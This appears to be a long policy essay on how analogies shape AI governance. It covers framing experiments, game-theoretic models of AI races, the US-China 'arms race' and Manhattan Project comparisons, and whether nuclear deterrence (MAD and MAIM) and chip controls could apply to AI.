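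In another version of the story, the general digs a tunnel under the mines. This suggests cutting a path to the tumor, but the puzzle rules out an operation. Eight of the ten students who read this version still proposed some kind of operation, compared with 43 percent of the students in the other groups. The researchers counted every idea a student mentioned, including those the student then rejected. So a misleading story can bring a bad idea to mind, but many of these students doubted the idea as soon as they had it.

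The stories also led people to propose fewer other solutions. In the experiment with 143 students, those who read no story proposed 2.1 other treatments on average, compared with 1.2 among those who read about the attack on the fortress. For example, 28 percent of the students who read no story suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with 2 percent of those who read the fortress story. This may be the most important result for policy, because someone who thinks about AI only through nuclear treaties may never consider a remedy that the treaties don't contain, such as repairing a model after its release.

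### Boxcars and small boats

The psychologist Thomas Gilovich tested whether people's decisions are swayed by resemblances that have no bearing on them. In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), he asked 42 political science students how the United States should respond to an invented crisis in which an aggressive country threatened a small democratic neighbor. The important facts were the same for everyone, but some details varied. One version recalled the Second World War, with refugees fleeing in boxcars and officials being briefed in Winston Churchill Hall. Another recalled the Vietnam War, with refugees fleeing in small boats and a briefing in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the secretary of state during that war.

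The students who read the version with the boxcars recommended more forceful intervention. The name of a conference room has no bearing on whether force would succeed, so these students relied on a lesson they had no reason to prefer, given the facts of the crisis. The study had only 42 participants, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Is crime a beast or a virus?

A metaphor can suggest an analogy without anyone arguing for it. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, had 485 students read a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a "wild beast preying on" the city, and half that it was a "virus infecting" it. The crime figures were identical. When the students wrote down what Addison should do, 74 percent of the beast group favored enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56 percent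 of the virus group. The rest of the virus group wanted to look for causes or to reduce poverty and improve schools. Only 15 students named the metaphor as the most influential part of the report, while most pointed to the statistics.

In further experiments, changing a single word in the report's opening sentence from "beast" to "virus" was enough to produce a similar difference. The words had no effect when people only supplied a synonym for one of them and then read a report that contained neither. The metaphor influenced which aspect of the problem people wanted to investigate when it came at the start of the report, but not when it came at the end. The two psychologists concluded that people use the metaphor to interpret what they read after it. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013) reported that the effect persisted when people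 chose from a list of policies instead of thinking up their own.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, later found no effect of the metaphor in any of four experiments, the largest with 1,026 participants. They added a version of the report that called crime a "problem", and in two of the experiments they also asked about policy preferences before people read the report. In those two, reading about rising crime moved people toward enforcement whichever word the report used.

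The original researchers, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* that people had come to see one of the five policies differently. In 2011 people rated neighborhood watch programs as closer to enforcement, but in 2014 a new group rated them as closer to social reform. Thibodeau and Boroditsky moved that policy to the reform category and pooled data from the largest of the four experiments with a new one of their own. The expected effect appeared, with 34.0 percent of the beast group and 29.6 percent of the virus group choosing enforcement. Under the old classification, the same data had shown the opposite effect. The reclassification is reasonable, but the evidence is weak because the direction of the result depends on how one answer is classified.

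Their other new experiment is more convincing because it left out the disputed policy and offered only two choices, street patrols or better education. They found a difference of about eight percentage points, which was barely statistically significant.

| Experiment | Participants | Favored enforcement after "beast" | Favored enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, several metaphors | 485 | 74% | 56% |
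| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, one word | 253 | 71% | 54% |
| Steen and colleagues, 2014, largest experiment, first choice | 1,026 (about a third read "problem") | 53% | 55% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, two choices | 521 | 61% | 53% |

The effect is probably real but much smaller than it first seemed. In 2011 the two psychologists wrote that a single metaphor could divide people more than party membership did. But in the 2015 two-choice experiment, 71 percent of Republicans and 49 percent of Democrats chose patrols, a gap nearly three times as large as the one between people who read the beast metaphor and people who read the virus metaphor.

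Research on other political topics also points to an effect. *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined 91 studies with 34,783 participants and found that metaphors shifted beliefs and attitudes compared with literal wording. The shift was larger when a whole message followed the logic of a comparison, such as a news story that covered an election as a military campaign, than when only the words were metaphorical. This difference is hard to interpret, because a story about campaign strategy also gives readers different information from a story about policies. Experiments may also understate the effect of metaphors in politics. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion*, a 2017 review of 109 studies, found that the metaphors scholars analyze in political texts are typically more negative and more extreme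 than those in experiments.

### What the public compares AI to

Between May 2023 and August 2024, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (*From tools to thieves*, 2025) asked a representative sample of Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ___ because ___". They sorted the 11,790 valid answers into 20 common types. The most frequent were a tool and a brain, with about 10 percent each, and a search engine, with 9 percent. In contrast, 0.5 percent of people called AI a thief. Over the period, the share of metaphors that made AI seem human rose by 34 percent, as more people described it as a teacher, a friend or an assistant.

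None of the 20 types is a weapon, an epidemic or a corporation, so the comparisons that dominate the policy debate may not be the ones that first occur to most people. But the question was about how AI works, which was unlikely to prompt comparisons with a bomb.

People who compared AI to a brain or a god tended to trust it more and were more willing to use it, while those who called it a thief trusted it less. But these links were modest. Demographics, use of AI tools and survey date together accounted for 12 percent of the variation in trust. Adding the type of metaphor raised this to 15 percent, and adding scores for how warm, competent and human-like each metaphor made AI seem raised it to 21 percent.

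Cheng and colleagues do not claim that the metaphors caused the attitudes. Someone who already distrusts AI may call it a thief for that reason. Participants also gave their metaphor before they answered the questions about trust, so thinking of the metaphor may have affected their answers.

A survey of this kind can't show whether talk of an arms race or of nuclear weapons changes support for AI policy. To test that, researchers would have to give everyone the same facts about AI, assign the comparison at random, and then ask about a specific policy. Judging by the later crime experiments, a single word would probably shift opinion by a few percentage points at most. A politician who repeats a comparison for years might shift it more, but a five-minute experiment couldn't measure that.

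### Do analogies mislead experts too?

The people in these experiments were mostly students and online workers who spent a few minutes on an unfamiliar problem and had nothing at stake. An AI researcher or a government official knows more about the subject, has longer to think, and has colleagues who will point out differences. Experts may also already hold firm views and pick whichever analogy supports them. The experiments therefore don't show how much a bad analogy would sway someone who works on AI policy.

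Gilovich tested experts outside politics by asking 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate invented players. They gave higher ratings when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position. Expertise evidently doesn't fully protect against weak analogies, but these groups were very small, and a coach who recruits a real player can watch him play.

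### Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu

Historical records show how officials used analogies when the stakes were high. In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson began a sustained bombing campaign against North Vietnam and sent large numbers of combat troops to the South. The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied these decisions in *Analogies at War* (1992), drawing on minutes and memos from inside the government and on interviews with former officials. Three comparisons were especially important:

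- Munich, where Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in 1938, suggested that giving in to an aggressor leads to a bigger war.
- Korea, where American troops had saved the South from a communist invasion in the early 1950s, suggested that intervention could succeed.
- Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces defeated the French in 1954, suggested that a Western army could lose.

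Khong argues that such analogies helped officials decide what kind of problem they faced, what was at stake and what to do about it. They also affected how officials judged each option's chances of success, morality and dangers.

Skeptics such as the historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. thought that politicians often choose a policy first and then search history for a case to support it. One of Khong's two main answers is that officials used the analogies in private, where they had no public to persuade. At a White House meeting on July 21, 1965, Under Secretary of State George Ball argued that the United States could not win, and Henry Cabot Lodge, who was about to return to Saigon as ambassador, replied with the Munich analogy. This doesn't settle the matter, because officials also have to persuade each other.

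His other answer is better, because a general wish to stop communism can explain why Johnson intervened, but not why he chose gradual bombing and a limited ground war over the harsher options he had. The Korean analogy can explain both. In late 1950, American troops had advanced toward the Chinese border, and China had entered the war. Officials who had Korea in mind would want to fight, but without provoking China again. But China bordered North Vietnam, so they had reason to fear China without any analogy. Khong makes a good case that Korea influenced the form of the intervention, but it is hard to say how much.

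The officials did look for differences, though not evenly. Ball had pointed out in a memo of October 1964 that South Korea had a stable government and an army willing to fight, that it faced an open invasion, and that the United Nations supported its defense. South Vietnam had a weak government and a rebellion within its borders. His objections did not change the policy. In June 1965 the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote a memo that carefully examined the comparison with the French defeat, which counted against the war, and listed the ways America's position was better than France's had been.

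### Neustadt and May's lists

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught officials at Harvard how to use history, proposed a remedy in *Thinking in Time* (1986). Before comparing a situation with past cases, officials should write down what they know about it, what is unclear and what they presume. Then they should list how each past case that comes to mind is like the present one and how it differs.

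The order is important because an analogy tends to fill in the unclear parts before anyone has noticed that they are unclear. A list for the misuse of AI might start like this:

- Known: criminal groups already use general-purpose models.
- Unclear: how much the models add to what these groups could do anyway.
- Presumed: the next models will add more.

Anyone who then brings up nuclear smuggling can see that the comparison doesn't help with the unclear item. People who make the lists can't tell from them which differences are critical, since that depends on the mechanism, but they will find it harder to examine only the analogies they dislike.

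Neustadt and May also recommend asking what new information would change people's minds, a question they took from Russell Alexander, a professor of public health. In 1976 Alexander sat on a panel that advised the American government about a new strain of swine flu. Many officials feared a repeat of the 1918 influenza, which had killed tens of millions of people, and wanted to vaccinate the whole country. Alexander put his question to his colleagues, but nobody pursued it. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people, and the epidemic never came.

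## Is competition over AI an arms race?

In an arms race, each side arms because it fears the other. Each side's new weapons make the other less secure, so both keep arming and end up poorer without being any safer. Political scientists call the underlying trap the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps look to its rival like preparations for an attack. American officials often describe AI as a race against China and conclude that the country must move fast and regulate lightly. Rivalry alone doesn't justify that conclusion, which depends on what each side gains by going faster, and people who talk of a race seldom explain that.

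### Two payoff tables

Imagine two AI developers, A and B. Each can race, which means cutting safety work to get ahead, or hold back. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's, and higher numbers are better. These payoffs make the situation a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing in both cases, and B is in the same position, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. A would gain by racing even if it were certain that B would hold back, so trust would not help them. They need something that changes the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing.

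A stag hunt has different payoffs. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag together, but may each chase a hare instead.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here A does best by copying B. Suppose A thinks that B will hold back with probability p. Holding back then gives A 4p on average, and racing gives 3p + 2(1 − p), which is p + 2. Holding back is therefore at least as good as racing when p is at least two thirds. Two developers with that much confidence in each other can both hold back, and neither has a reason to cheat. With less confidence both will race, although both would prefer that neither did.

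An observer who saw either pair cutting its safety work would call it a race, so the word doesn't identify which table applies. Researchers have used both games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives a prisoner's dilemma between countries by assuming that a country's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. The formula leaves out accidents, so a country that follows it never has a reason to slow down.

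### When an unsafe win harms the winner

The tables differ mainly in whether winning alone is better than holding back together. One reason it might not be is that a developer who cuts corners may build something that harms the developer too.

Adding the risk of disaster to the first table shows how much this matters. Suppose both developers lose L points on average if either one races. Before counting that loss, A still gains one point by racing, whatever B does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). A's choice to race adds the loss only if B holds back, since B's racing would cause it anyway. So if p is the chance that B holds back, A does at least as well by holding back when p × L is at least 1. If L is below 1, racing is always better for A. If L is 2, p must be at least one half, and if L is 5, at least one fifth.

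Two people can therefore agree about how fierce the rivalry is but disagree about whether to race, because they disagree about L. Comparisons with nuclear weapons make L easy to overlook, since a bomb mostly harms the people it falls on. But in 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which would have killed the bomb's builders too. His calculations were flawed, but some worry remained when the Americans went ahead with the first test in 1945.

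Racing can also be good for both sides. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which two players can expect 68 points each if both always develop unsafely, and 59 each if both always develop safely. The unsafe players also risk losing everything at the end. By these figures, an agreement to hold back would leave both players worse off unless that risk is above about 13 percent.

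### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model

In the payoff tables, developers either race or don't. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let them choose how much safety to give up. Their model makes these assumptions:

- Each of n teams has an ability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
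- The team with the highest ability minus safety builds the first powerful AI.
- That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
- Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams and lies between 0 and 1.

A disaster thus harms the winner as much as anyone, and no team prefers it to a rival's success, but the teams may still cut safety. When nobody knows anyone's ability, including their own, a team that lowers its safety level s by a small step raises its chance of winning by that step divided by µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The step also adds to the risk of disaster, but only if the team wins, which happens 1/n of the time. The teams stop cutting when the expected gain equals the expected loss, so se/µ = 1/n, and s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is more than 1, they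 choose complete safety.

With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1.5, s is 0.75, so the chance of disaster is one in four. The table gives the chance of disaster for the same µ under each of the model's three assumptions about what teams know.

| | Teams know nobody's ability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
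| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

More teams and more enmity between them raise the risk in this model, although extra teams can lower it when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters a lot. Surprisingly, the risk also rises when teams know more. A leader who sees a rival close behind cuts back on safety to stay ahead, while teams that know nothing can't react to each other.

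That last result depends on details of the model. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) presents a later model in which public information is less risky than private information. When states learn about each other's capabilities, they may compete less if they find they are far apart, or cut safety drastically if they find they are close. Neither model alone is a sound basis for a policy of secrecy or openness.

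The 2013 model is a formal analogy. It assumes that safety always slows a team down, which may not be true of AI. Companies also want reliable products, and some safety work makes an AI model more useful to its buyers.

### When safety work raises the risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states that learn over multiple periods. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version of a technology, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version gives a state its best chance of winning, but it also carries the greatest risk of a disaster, which would hurt the rival as well. Losing the race is less harmful to a state than a disaster. A state that learns enough can eventually deploy the technology without any risk, unless its rival ends the race first.

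Because the states can wait, safety research can backfire. In one worked example, where enmity is fairly low, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt carries less than about a 17 percent chance of disaster. Above about 20 percent, neither deploys anything while one of them is behind, and if they draw level they use only a weaker version. If researchers reduce the risk per attempt from 22 to 16 percent, a disaster becomes more likely overall, because states that would have waited go ahead.

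Competition over fully autonomous weapons may be a real arms race. Major military powers have held back from fielding these weapons for fear of terrible mistakes, but a modest gain in reliability could lead them to go ahead while serious risks remain.

This isn't an argument against safety research in general. If the states are already deploying their most powerful version, which is more likely when enmity is high, making it safer reduces the risk. A large enough safety improvement helps in any case. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share partial results, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead.

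They also found that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. A state that is far behind gives up, and one that has drawn level can compete without being reckless. A rival is dangerous when it is behind, hates to lose, and could still win by cutting corners. Hatz summarizes the model as a warning about closely matched competitors, but that holds only when enmity is moderate or the weaker state has little chance of winning. When enmity and the weaker state's chance of winning are both high, a close race is safer.

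Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from 12 to 14 months. Stafford and colleagues' 2022 model implies that, if enmity is high, pushing China back a little could make things worse, because a competitor that had been level would now be behind and frustrated. They warn against taking such advice directly from their results. They are more confident about the effect of enmity, which never lowers the risk in their model and often raises it.

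### The case against the label

Hatz found that scholars mostly reject "arms race" as a name for AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology. This is a good reason, since in an arms race each side's gains make the other less secure, and a country that improves the AI in its hospitals doesn't make its rival less secure. Most accept, however, that there could be an arms race in military AI.

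Private companies lead the competition, and Poneman (2024) noted in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* that the intellectual property and investment are also in the private sector. A company that falls behind loses customers, which is different from losing a war.

The competition also has no obvious finish line. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that a leader can't stay far ahead because knowledge about AI leaks. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked. But the release proved that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads have lasted for decades in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, where success depends on factories and manufacturing experience, and that an AI able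 to improve itself could extend its owner's lead, though they expect diminishing returns. The self-improvement exception matters because AI already does a growing share of AI research, and anyone who expects returns to stay high has reason to think a finish line exists.

China may not be racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks. In 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that it did not appear to be. They thought that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was close, and that the government cared more about getting existing AI into use across the economy. In their view, the race to AGI was between American companies.

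Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* added evidence in May 2026 that China's main plan for AI never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions only exploring paths to general AI, and the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as a serious state program would require. The article isn't independent support, because it draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote. But it also reports that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba say they want to build AGI, though they have far less money than their American rivals.

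The National Interest (2025) published the opposite view, that China is the country applying the lessons of the Manhattan Project, in a race for military AI. Both accounts can be true, since a government may want better weapons without believing in AGI. Published plans are also weak evidence about secret programs. But people who claim that China is racing toward AGI need positive evidence, and the public record contains little.

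### Firms and armies

These objections apply more to the term "arms race" than to the worry that competition leads developers to cut corners. Competitors are under pressure to do so whenever each expects to lose something important by being slower, even without weapons, states or a finish line. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees two barely controlled races, one among roughly five companies and one between two superpowers. The 2013 model applies equally well to companies and countries, since its "teams" could be either.

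Competitors may take large risks even when they would suffer the harm themselves. Stafford and colleagues cite the American military's rapid shift from biplanes to jets around the Second World War, when aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people.

The original mechanism of an arms race does apply to military AI, because each side's autonomous weapons threaten the other. The American secretary of defense, Pete Hegseth, has openly accepted the trade-off, saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means the match between what an AI system does and what people want.

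Competition between companies and competition between countries create similar pressure but have different remedies. A government can pass a law that requires every company in its country to do the same safety work, so none has to trust its domestic rivals to do it. No government can impose such a law on both the United States and China. People who oppose domestic safety laws often cite the competition between countries. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Anyone who makes that argument has to show that the tests would cause a long enough delay to matter and that China would use the time in a dangerous way.

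### The German bomb and the missile gap

A state can understand how arms races work and still be wrong about its rival. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) describes two cases in which American experts wrongly believed they were in a desperate race.

Many scientists, including Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi, pushed for the atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. In June 1942 Hitler decided against an all-out effort. His armaments chief, Albert Speer, and the German physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the country needed the materials and workers elsewhere. The Americans didn't know this. Their program grew to 0.4 percent of national output in 1944, and it continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, ten weeks before the first test. Soviet spies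 stole enough from it to speed up the Soviet bomb. Szilard later described his part in the American program as the greatest mistake of his life.

In the late 1950s American officials feared a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). National Intelligence Estimate 11-5-58, from August 1958, projected that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. In 1961 a new estimate put the number at four, all at one site. The United States had about 40. By then it had rushed its own missiles into service, which is part of the reason a president now has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

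The mistake about the missile gap was easier to avoid than the one about the bomb. The Bulletin considers the scientists right to press for a bomb in 1942, given how little they knew, which seems right. The Army and the Navy doubted that there was a missile gap, but the officials in charge sidelined them. The 1958 estimate also concerned what Soviet industry could build, and people easily mistook it for a forecast of what it would build. People could make the same mistake about AI, because China clearly has the engineers and companies to attempt AGI, whether or not its government has decided to.

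*Information Hazards in AI Races* connects such errors with the formal models. An actor that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability and too little in safety, creating more risk than if it knew the truth. Such overestimates may be especially likely with AI, because software is harder to count than missiles and a country can fake progress fairly easily.

Two mistaken races can't show how often races are mistaken, and the Bulletin chose them to support its argument. The Soviet Union was working on a bomb after the war and tested one in 1949. The Bulletin's reassurance that the United States was comfortably ahead in AI in 2022 is also out of date. The two cases still give a reason to demand evidence about a rival before starting to race, and to listen to people inside government who doubt the threat.

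### Manhattan Project 2

In its 2024 report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the competition "Manhattan Project 2". His department later posted that AI was "the next Manhattan Project" and that the United States would win, according to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*. The White House has also tied its Genesis Mission for AI to the wartime program, as historian Adam Tooze noted in *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* (2026), a Chinese-language Caixin column that rejects the comparison.

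The commission's recommendation assumes that a government sprint would produce a lasting lead. The Manhattan Project produced a lead because the government gathered scientists, materials and money that no company would have assembled for a weapon. AI companies have already gathered the resources they need, so it is unclear what a sprint would add apart from more money and secrecy. Any lead might also be short-lived, since the American monopoly on the bomb ended after four years despite much tighter security than AI companies have.

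Gibbons doesn't reject the nuclear comparison completely, because she thinks it usefully draws attention to how much power one person can hold. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. She adds that the harm from a model comes later and less directly, when other people misuse it. She concludes that the government needs "space and time" to deal with the threats from advanced AI, both of which a sprint would reduce.

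*The Manhattan Trap* makes a sharper objection to racing toward superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Advocates of a race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, China would have good reason to see an American program as a threat to its existence and might sabotage or attack it. Advocates could reply that China doesn't know how important superintelligence is, but then China would not be racing. They could also reply that the program would stay secret, which is unlikely at the necessary scale, or that China expects to win, which requires a close race that the United States might lose. The argument is persuasive against anyone who assumes a decisive military advantage, but it doesn't apply to the more modest case for staying ahead in AI as in any other industry.

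Racing language is nevertheless common in recent American policy. The 2025 AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", opens by saying that the United States is racing for "global dominance" in AI. In a legislative framework published in March 2026, the White House asked Congress to stop states from acting against a "national strategy to achieve global AI dominance". In May, President Trump postponed an order on the voluntary review of new models, saying that the country was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. He signed a weaker version on June 2.

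The history of the nuclear arms race doesn't support dropping safety rules. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) points out that American nuclear researchers developed the first formal methods for analyzing the risks of powerful technologies while the United States was competing with the Soviet Union. Officials now cite a race with China as a reason to set such methods aside.

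In *Against historic normalization* (2026), Tooze objects to the comparison for another reason. He argues that people find the nuclear arms race a comforting precedent because they know governments managed it and the West won the Cold War. Nobody knows how the competition over AI will end.

### Can the label make itself true?

Ó hÉigeartaigh has warned for years about describing AI competition as a race. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) described the dangers of this language soon after China announced its ambitions in AI, but acknowledged that the language also reflected real changes in strategy. Han and colleagues argue that believing in a race may lead people to cut corners whether or not the race is real.

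The payoff tables show when this could happen. In the stag hunt, if a developer thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the other will hold back, its expected payoff is 2.8 from holding back and 2.7 from racing, so it holds back. If talk of a race lowers that chance to 60 percent, the expected payoff is 2.4 from holding back and 2.6 from racing, so the developer races, even though the technology and the payoffs in the table are the same. The other developer sees this and races too. In a prisoner's dilemma, such talk does not change the choice, because racing has the higher payoff whatever the other developer does. The "arms race" label is therefore most dangerous where restraint was possible. Hostile talk could also increase enmity, which would raise the risk in both race models.

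Whether it has happened is harder to establish. In the United States, politicians and companies have cited the race as a reason to block or weaken particular rules, though some of them would have opposed those rules anyway. The evidence from China is thinner. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai said that the first line of the American plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails, but this is one person's remark. American warnings of a race with China go back to 2017, and the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, which is probably a clearer sign of hostility than any speech. If Transformer is right about Chinese policy, none of this had led China to start a state program to build AGI by the spring of 2026.

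## Can the methods that contained nuclear weapons contain AI?

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Nine countries now have them, far fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963. Luck may explain part of this, but people mostly credit three methods: deterrence, control of the materials that bombs need, and international institutions. People have proposed a version of each for AI. The methods work in different ways, so one may work for AI even if another doesn't.

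### What mutual assured destruction needs

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by making the consequences too severe. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe how American policy came to adopt the best-known form of deterrence, mutual assured destruction (MAD). In the 1940s and 1950s, the United States had more and better nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union and tried to keep its lead. By the early 1960s it had lost much of that lead, and policy shifted to MAD, the idea that neither side could win a nuclear war and so neither should start one.

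MAD needs at least three things:

- Surviving forces. Each side must have weapons that would survive the other's first strike, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) explains. Strategists call this a second-strike capability, and a guest on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, described it as the central pillar of nuclear deterrence.
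- Attribution. The victim must know who attacked, or it has nobody to retaliate against.
- A clear trigger. Both sides must know which act would bring retaliation. A nuclear attack on a country's cities is hard to misread.

Even with all three, the balance had to be maintained. Both sides kept seeking an advantage by developing missiles that carried several warheads and defenses against the other's missiles. Arms control treaties then limited some of the weapons that upset the balance.

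### Sabotage before success

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang adapted mutual assured destruction (MAD) to AI. They expect that if one state tries to dominate the world through superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. The sabotage could escalate from covert hacking to missile strikes on data centers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and conclude that the threat of sabotage can deter states from trying.

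| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What brings the response | A nuclear attack | A rival's attempt to dominate through AI |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the attempt succeeds |
| The response | Nuclear retaliation | Sabotage, from hacking to strikes on data centers |
| What the responder has to know | Who attacked | How close the rival is to success |
| What the target loses | Its cities | Time and equipment |

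Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), a state can wait until it is certain that it has been attacked before retaliating, because its submarines will survive. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) relies instead on the threat to sabotage a rival's AI project. A state would have to act on a forecast that the rival will build superintelligence, because a rival that already has it might be able to block the sabotage.

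Whether sabotage is worthwhile depends heavily on how likely a state thinks its rival is to succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that the rival's success would do the state 100 points of harm, sabotage has a 50 percent chance of preventing it, and the risk of provoking a conflict adds 20 points of expected harm. Sabotage is then worthwhile only if the state puts the chance that the rival is about to succeed above 40 percent. If the rival keeps backups elsewhere and sabotage has only a 25 percent chance of working, the threshold rises to 80 percent. Two governments with different forecasts will therefore disagree about whether an attack is coming, and a developer that expects its rivals to be unsure may risk one.

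The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* gives reasons to think that governments would often be unsure whether a rival had built superintelligence. When the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters. Some senior American officials still refused to believe the Soviets had a bomb until they saw further intelligence. No filter would detect the first superintelligence, and people might recognize it only gradually. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) may therefore lack the clear trigger that mutual assured destruction (MAD) has.

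Hendrycks and his co-authors anticipated part of this. They expect states to spy on each other's AI projects, and large projects are hard to hide. They also want governments to spell out in advance how they would escalate, and to build data centers far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. They argue more generally that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, whether or not anyone approves of it, because sabotaging a large AI project is relatively easy.

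The reply about spying is only half convincing. A spy can find out how many chips a company has and what its researchers are working on. But the company itself may not know whether its next training run will produce superintelligence, so stealing its documents wouldn't settle the question. The last reply is better. A government planning an all-out sprint should certainly expect sabotage, but that doesn't mean the threat of sabotage will keep the peace. The name echoes MAD, which makes it easy to assume that it will.

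Analysts also disagree about whether rivals would have enough reason to attack. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence will not overturn mutual nuclear vulnerability. If he is right, a country with nuclear weapons could still deter a rival that had far better AI, and would have less need to bomb its data centers. Others think AI could find hidden submarines and mobile missiles, allowing an attacker to destroy a country's ability to retaliate. The Modern War Institute thinks AI could help the side that hides as much as the side that searches, for instance by running underwater drones that imitate submarines. Nobody knows which effect will be larger, and the case for MAIM depends heavily on the answer.

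Past attacks on nuclear programs are a closer parallel to MAIM than MAD is. States have sabotaged or bombed other countries' programs before they produced a weapon. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and a computer worm called Stuxnet wrecked centrifuges in Iran around 2010. These attacks caused damage and delay, but neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear program in the early 1960s but held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. These few cases suggest that great powers could sabotage each other's programs but would hesitate to, even when they can see the program and know its purpose.

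### Why chips resemble uranium

The second method is to control fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without it, and making it takes large, expensive plants. A government that controls the material therefore controls who can build a weapon, even if the design is no longer secret.

In a 2024 paper on computing power and AI governance, Girish Sastry and colleagues proposed controlling AI similarly, through the chips that developers use to train models. As Hatz summarizes their argument, chips are physical objects that only a few firms make, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. The conclusion to test is that governments could keep a dangerous capability out of most hands by controlling who gets large numbers of advanced chips.

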